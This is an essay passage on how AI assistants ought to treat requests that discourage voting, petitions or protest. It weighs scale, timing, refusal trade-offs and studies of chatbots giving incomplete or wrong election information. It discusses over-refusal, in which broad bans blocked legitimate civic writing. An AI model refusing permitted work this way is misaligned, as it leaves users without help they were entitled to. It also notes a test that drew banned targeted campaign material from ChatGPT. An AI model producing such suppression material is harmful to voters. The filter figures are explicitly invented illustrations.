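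It often helps to ask whether the audience would endorse the sender's aim if they knew it. The leader's supporters want fairer elections, so they would probably accept her trying to keep them at home for that purpose. Candidate A's supporters would not accept candidate B trying to keep them at home. A young man planning revenge might reject the youth worker's aim tonight and be grateful for it next week, but his view matters less than the audience's view in the other cases because his intended victim also has a claim to protection.

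The principle is much the same for any audience size, but a larger audience raises the stakes and so justifies more checking. If a message keeps one reader in 200 from voting, a letter to 200 people prevents one vote and a text to 200,000 prevents 1,000. OpenAI distinguishes between kinds of campaign work by scale. It allows brainstorming slogans or editing a speech but bans individually tailored campaign messages, even if a person reviews each one before it goes out.

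Timing matters because a missed chance to act can be permanent. Someone discouraged from signing a petition can still sign next month if it is open. If a leader discourages her supporters from voting two months before an election, her opponents have time to respond and her supporters have time to change their minds. They don't if her message arrives as the polls are closing. The chance to vote may also be lost before election day. Where registration closes weeks earlier, a false rumour that stops someone from registering can keep them from voting, even if they learn the truth the morning after the deadline.

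An assistant can check a message's claims and see when a user asks for 5,000 versions, but it usually can't tell who the user is or where the text will go. It can include the sponsor's name in the message. This does little to prevent abuse, because a dishonest user can delete the name. But if the user asks for the text to appear to come from somebody else, the assistant can tell that he wants to mislead readers about its source.

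### Comparing each request with a request to mobilize

One shortcut is to treat a request to discourage people exactly like the matching request to mobilize them. Under this rule, an assistant that will write an essay in favour of voting should also write one in favour of abstaining. If it refuses to invent an election date to keep people from voting, it should also refuse to invent a fine for not voting to get them to the polls. The rule gives the right answer in these cases and prevents an assistant from enforcing its maker's view that participation is always good.

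A blanket ban on demobilization would also cause a problem in an Italian repeal referendum, where, as described earlier, opponents of repeal may do best by staying at home. An assistant that wrote appeals to vote but refused to write appeals to abstain would be helping the supporters of repeal.

The rule is much harder to apply to campaigns. If candidate B's consultant asks for content that discourages candidate A's supporters from voting, it isn't obvious what the matching request is. It could be a request to mobilize candidate B's supporters. Both requests would benefit the same campaign, but a reminder to vote helps B's supporters get the result they want, while a reason to stay home works against A's supporters. The match could instead be a request to mobilize candidate A's supporters, but candidate B's consultant would never make that request.

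The rule that an assistant should treat requests to discourage an action the same as requests to encourage it fails completely for violence. An assistant following it would have to write both a campaign against revenge attacks and a campaign for them, or write neither. The rule also fails for accurate advice that noncitizens may be breaking the law if they vote. That advice discourages some people from voting, but the matching message would encourage them to commit a crime.

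The employer's letter falls between these extremes. An assistant should help the union and the employer equally well with their arguments, but the union has no equivalent of the employer's hint that he might close the site. The comparison works best for checking how an assistant handles opinions. Testers could ask for essays and speeches on opposing sides and compare their quality, much as Anthropic marks a model down if it defends one political position at length and the opposing one in a sentence.

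### How strict to be

One argument against strict rules is that many people discuss not voting for ordinary reasons. Anthropic once banned all campaign and lobbying content. When it later narrowed the ban, it explained that users had said the ban also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. Strict rules can also help the powerful. An AI that refuses to draft an appeal to boycott a sham election helps the government staging the vote, while state broadcasters can urge people to vote without an AI.

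People who lose a vote because of a hidden campaign may never find out about it, so they can't complain. A student whose essay an assistant refuses to write knows immediately, and she can object or write it herself. Companies therefore hear far more about refusals than about successful manipulation, which could make them too lenient.

The disagreement depends on how many legitimate requests a filter refuses and how much harm it prevents, which can be illustrated with invented figures. Suppose that among 10,000 requests for reasons not to vote, 20 come from covert campaigns. A strict filter stops 18 of those and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest, which is 499 requests, or about 28 for every campaign it stops. That is a high ratio, but many people would accept it if each campaign would have reached 100,000 people and kept 0.5% of them at home, because the filter would then have saved 9,000 votes.

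The filter saves those votes only if its refusals stop the campaigns. A consultant can write 50 gloomy words himself in a few minutes, but without AI he can't easily clone a voice, write 5,000 tailored versions in 12 languages or hold thousands of conversations at once. The cloned Biden audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024). Refusals probably protect voters most when users would struggle to do the work without AI, and least when they want a single page of argument.

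This suggests that assistants should help readily with single texts but be strict about impersonation, tailoring and automation. Someone could still build a campaign by requesting texts one at a time. The assistant can't see that pattern within one conversation, but a company can look for it across an account, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have teams that investigate coordinated misuse. A broad written ban such as OpenAI's gives its team grounds to close an account even if each message looked harmless, but honest users can't tell from the word "demobilization" whether the company would object to their boycott appeal.

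A written ban does not guarantee that an assistant will refuse. In a simple experiment, Mozilla (2024) obtained targeted campaign material from ChatGPT, although OpenAI prohibited such material at the time.

### Discouragement nobody asked for

An assistant can also keep people from voting while trying to help them. De la Fuente and colleagues asked six models ordinary questions about voting in ten US states in June 2026. Of the English answers, 12% were inaccurate or outdated, and another 16% left out something, such as a deadline, that could keep someone from voting successfully. GPT-5.5 gave complete and accurate answers 89% of the time, and Muse Spark did so 61% of the time.

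Some of the mistakes made voting look harder than it was. Several models said that an absentee voter in Minnesota needed a registered Minnesota voter or a notary as a witness, although any adult US citizen has been allowed to be the witness since 2024. All six models said in at least one language that Pennsylvania could reject a postal ballot solely because the date on the envelope was missing or incorrect, although a court had ruled in 2025 that it could not. Some answers didn't tell people without the required identification that they could cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside and count if the voter proves eligible. Nobody intends these errors, but people who believe them may give up on voting, just as they might if they believed a hostile rumour.

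Other errors cause people's attempts to fail. Five of the six models gave the deadline for fixing a mismatched signature in Arizona as five business days, but the limit for 2026 was five calendar days. A voter who relied on that answer could miss the deadline.

In Spanish, 55% of the responses were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. When people asked in Spanish whether they could vote by mail, 42% of the answers were complete, 35 percentage points fewer than in English. Most of the overall gap came from omissions. People would call it voter suppression if a campaign deliberately gave Spanish speakers less complete instructions.

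The researchers chose states whose rules had recently changed, and tested five of the six models through developer connections instead of the apps that voters use. OpenAI has since added registration and polling information from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan group that works with election officials to compile it, so ChatGPT may now do better. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no factual errors in 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search early that year. But ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election site in only 39.4% of its answers, so a voter who gets correct instructions may still not know where to register. Neither study tracked whether users voted.

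A good answer to a practical question about voting includes the next step and what to do if something goes wrong. For example, "You need identification" is incomplete if the voter can sign a statement instead. If a rule has changed recently or depends on the county, the assistant should say so and link to the office that decides. When someone asks where to vote, the assistant shouldn't add its opinion that the trip isn't worth it, and it shouldn't lecture someone who mentions that she isn't planning to go.

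### Being accurate about low odds

When a user asks whether her vote matters, an assistant can discourage her by giving only an accurate number. In the 2008 presidential race, the average chance that one vote would decide the election was 1 in 60 million, but the chance was about six times higher in the states where a vote counted most. If she is asking about a presidential race, the assistant should therefore ask where she lives before giving her the odds.

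The assistant should also ask what else is on the ballot, since one trip to the polls lets her vote in every contest and gives her several chances to make a difference. If Mulligan and Hunter's historical averages applied to her, her chance of casting a pivotal vote for either Congress or the state legislature would be about 1 in 12,800. The assistant should say that this is still unlikely. Telling her that every vote could change history would exaggerate her influence, and she might trust the assistant less when she did the arithmetic.

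The odds are only part of the answer to her question, since duty or concern for other people can still make voting worthwhile. Some people reasonably conclude that an hour at a food bank does more good than voting, or that they don't know enough to choose. An assistant can set out these considerations and ask which of them matter to her, without treating not voting as a failure or as the clever answer.

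The same approach works for petitions and protests. If a petition has 300 signatures and the council isn't obliged to discuss it until it has 1,000, the assistant should say that instead of "Petitions never work", which is false as well as discouraging. The user can then decide whether to collect more signatures, write to a councillor or drop the matter. If no realistic route exists, the assistant should say so plainly, limit the claim to this petition and this council, and explain what would have to change.

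A user discussing politics who says that nothing she does makes any difference may be talking about the council or about her life. The assistant should ask which she means before offering statistics. If she means her life, it should ask how she is and tell her where she can get help.
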